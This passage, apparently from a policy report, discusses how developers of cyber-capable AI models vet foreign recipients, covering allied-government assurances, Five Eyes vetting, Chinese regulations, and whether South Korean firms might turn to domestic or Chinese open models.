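But an allied government has its own interests, and may be reluctant to report a problem at a national champion. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, an obvious candidate to vouch for Korean companies, is itself a Glasswing member that wanted access back. An ally may also know little about what a company's subsidiary does in China. The developer should therefore treat an ally's assurance as strong evidence about what the ally has inspected, but still do its own check.

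The recipient's home government can also help when the evidence is secret. American officials might show South Korean intelligence a report that they would never show to Anthropic or SK Telecom. The Koreans could investigate and reply only that the concern was confirmed, mistaken or still open. This would not work if the home government were itself implicated, or if its agencies leaked.

In April, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

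This is sensible, because a friendly agency can still have weak passwords or careless contractors. OpenAI hasn't published the results, and vetting a ministry as a user is different from letting it vouch for others. If only the Five Eyes governments could vouch for others, South Korea, Japan and most of the EU would be left out, along with many of the companies that build the world's chips and network equipment.

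### China's own limits

In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over advanced models. China's published rules differ considerably from American vetting. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many need a security assessment or registration. Regulators can have noncompliant foreign services blocked. The rules don't cover companies that use a model only internally, so the bigger obstacle for a Chinese firm that wants to use Claude for its own programming is Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

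Beijing is stricter about security products. Reuters reported in January 2026 that authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks. Palo Alto Networks has since begun building OpenAI's cyber models into its products, so the instruction would probably keep some Chinese companies from using those models even if OpenAI allowed it.

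Since 2020, China has also required licences to export certain AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation systems. But no published rule appears to stop foreigners from downloading Chinese open models, so a Korean carrier can run one without applying for approval.

### Whether allies will look elsewhere

The June cut-offs strengthened calls in South Korea for domestic models. Edaily's *'미토스 차단'에 비상 걸린 판교..."한국 독자 AI는 생존 문제* (2026) quotes someone in the industry in its headline calling such models a matter of survival. Ha Jung-woo, the president's former senior secretary for AI, wrote that such incidents could happen at any time and that the country needed both its own capabilities and global cooperation.

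Chinese open models have a similar attraction, because nobody can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, as saying that the American framework's exclusion of open models could help Chinese developers. In a June open letter reported by Tom's Hardware, about 100 security professionals argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". If they are right, a recipient loses less by switching to another developer's model.

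The alternatives still have serious drawbacks. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that it would be extremely difficult for South Korea's national AI project to replace the leading global models. Open models lag behind the leading ones, which matters most to a defender trying to find a flaw before an attacker does. A company that Washington suspects of ties to China would also invite more suspicion by adopting a Chinese model. The Trump administration has considered restricting how American companies host these models, which could affect allied companies with operations in the United States.

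Lim accepted that access would have conditions. He expected the United States to admit only "trusted countries" with very rigorous cybersecurity, and urged South Korea to use its strength in chipmaking to become one. Korean companies had already gone through Anthropic's security checks to join Glasswing, so they evidently thought access to the model was worth the checks.

Conditions alone therefore seem unlikely to drive allies away. Unpredictability is more likely to, because a carrier can't build its security around a tool it may lose overnight without explanation. *Anthropic*, an article from the German technology news site Heise, also reports an industry fear that an "electronic citizenship check" will become standard. A recipient can prepare for an audit or stop its Beijing office from using the model, but it can't change its engineers' citizenship.
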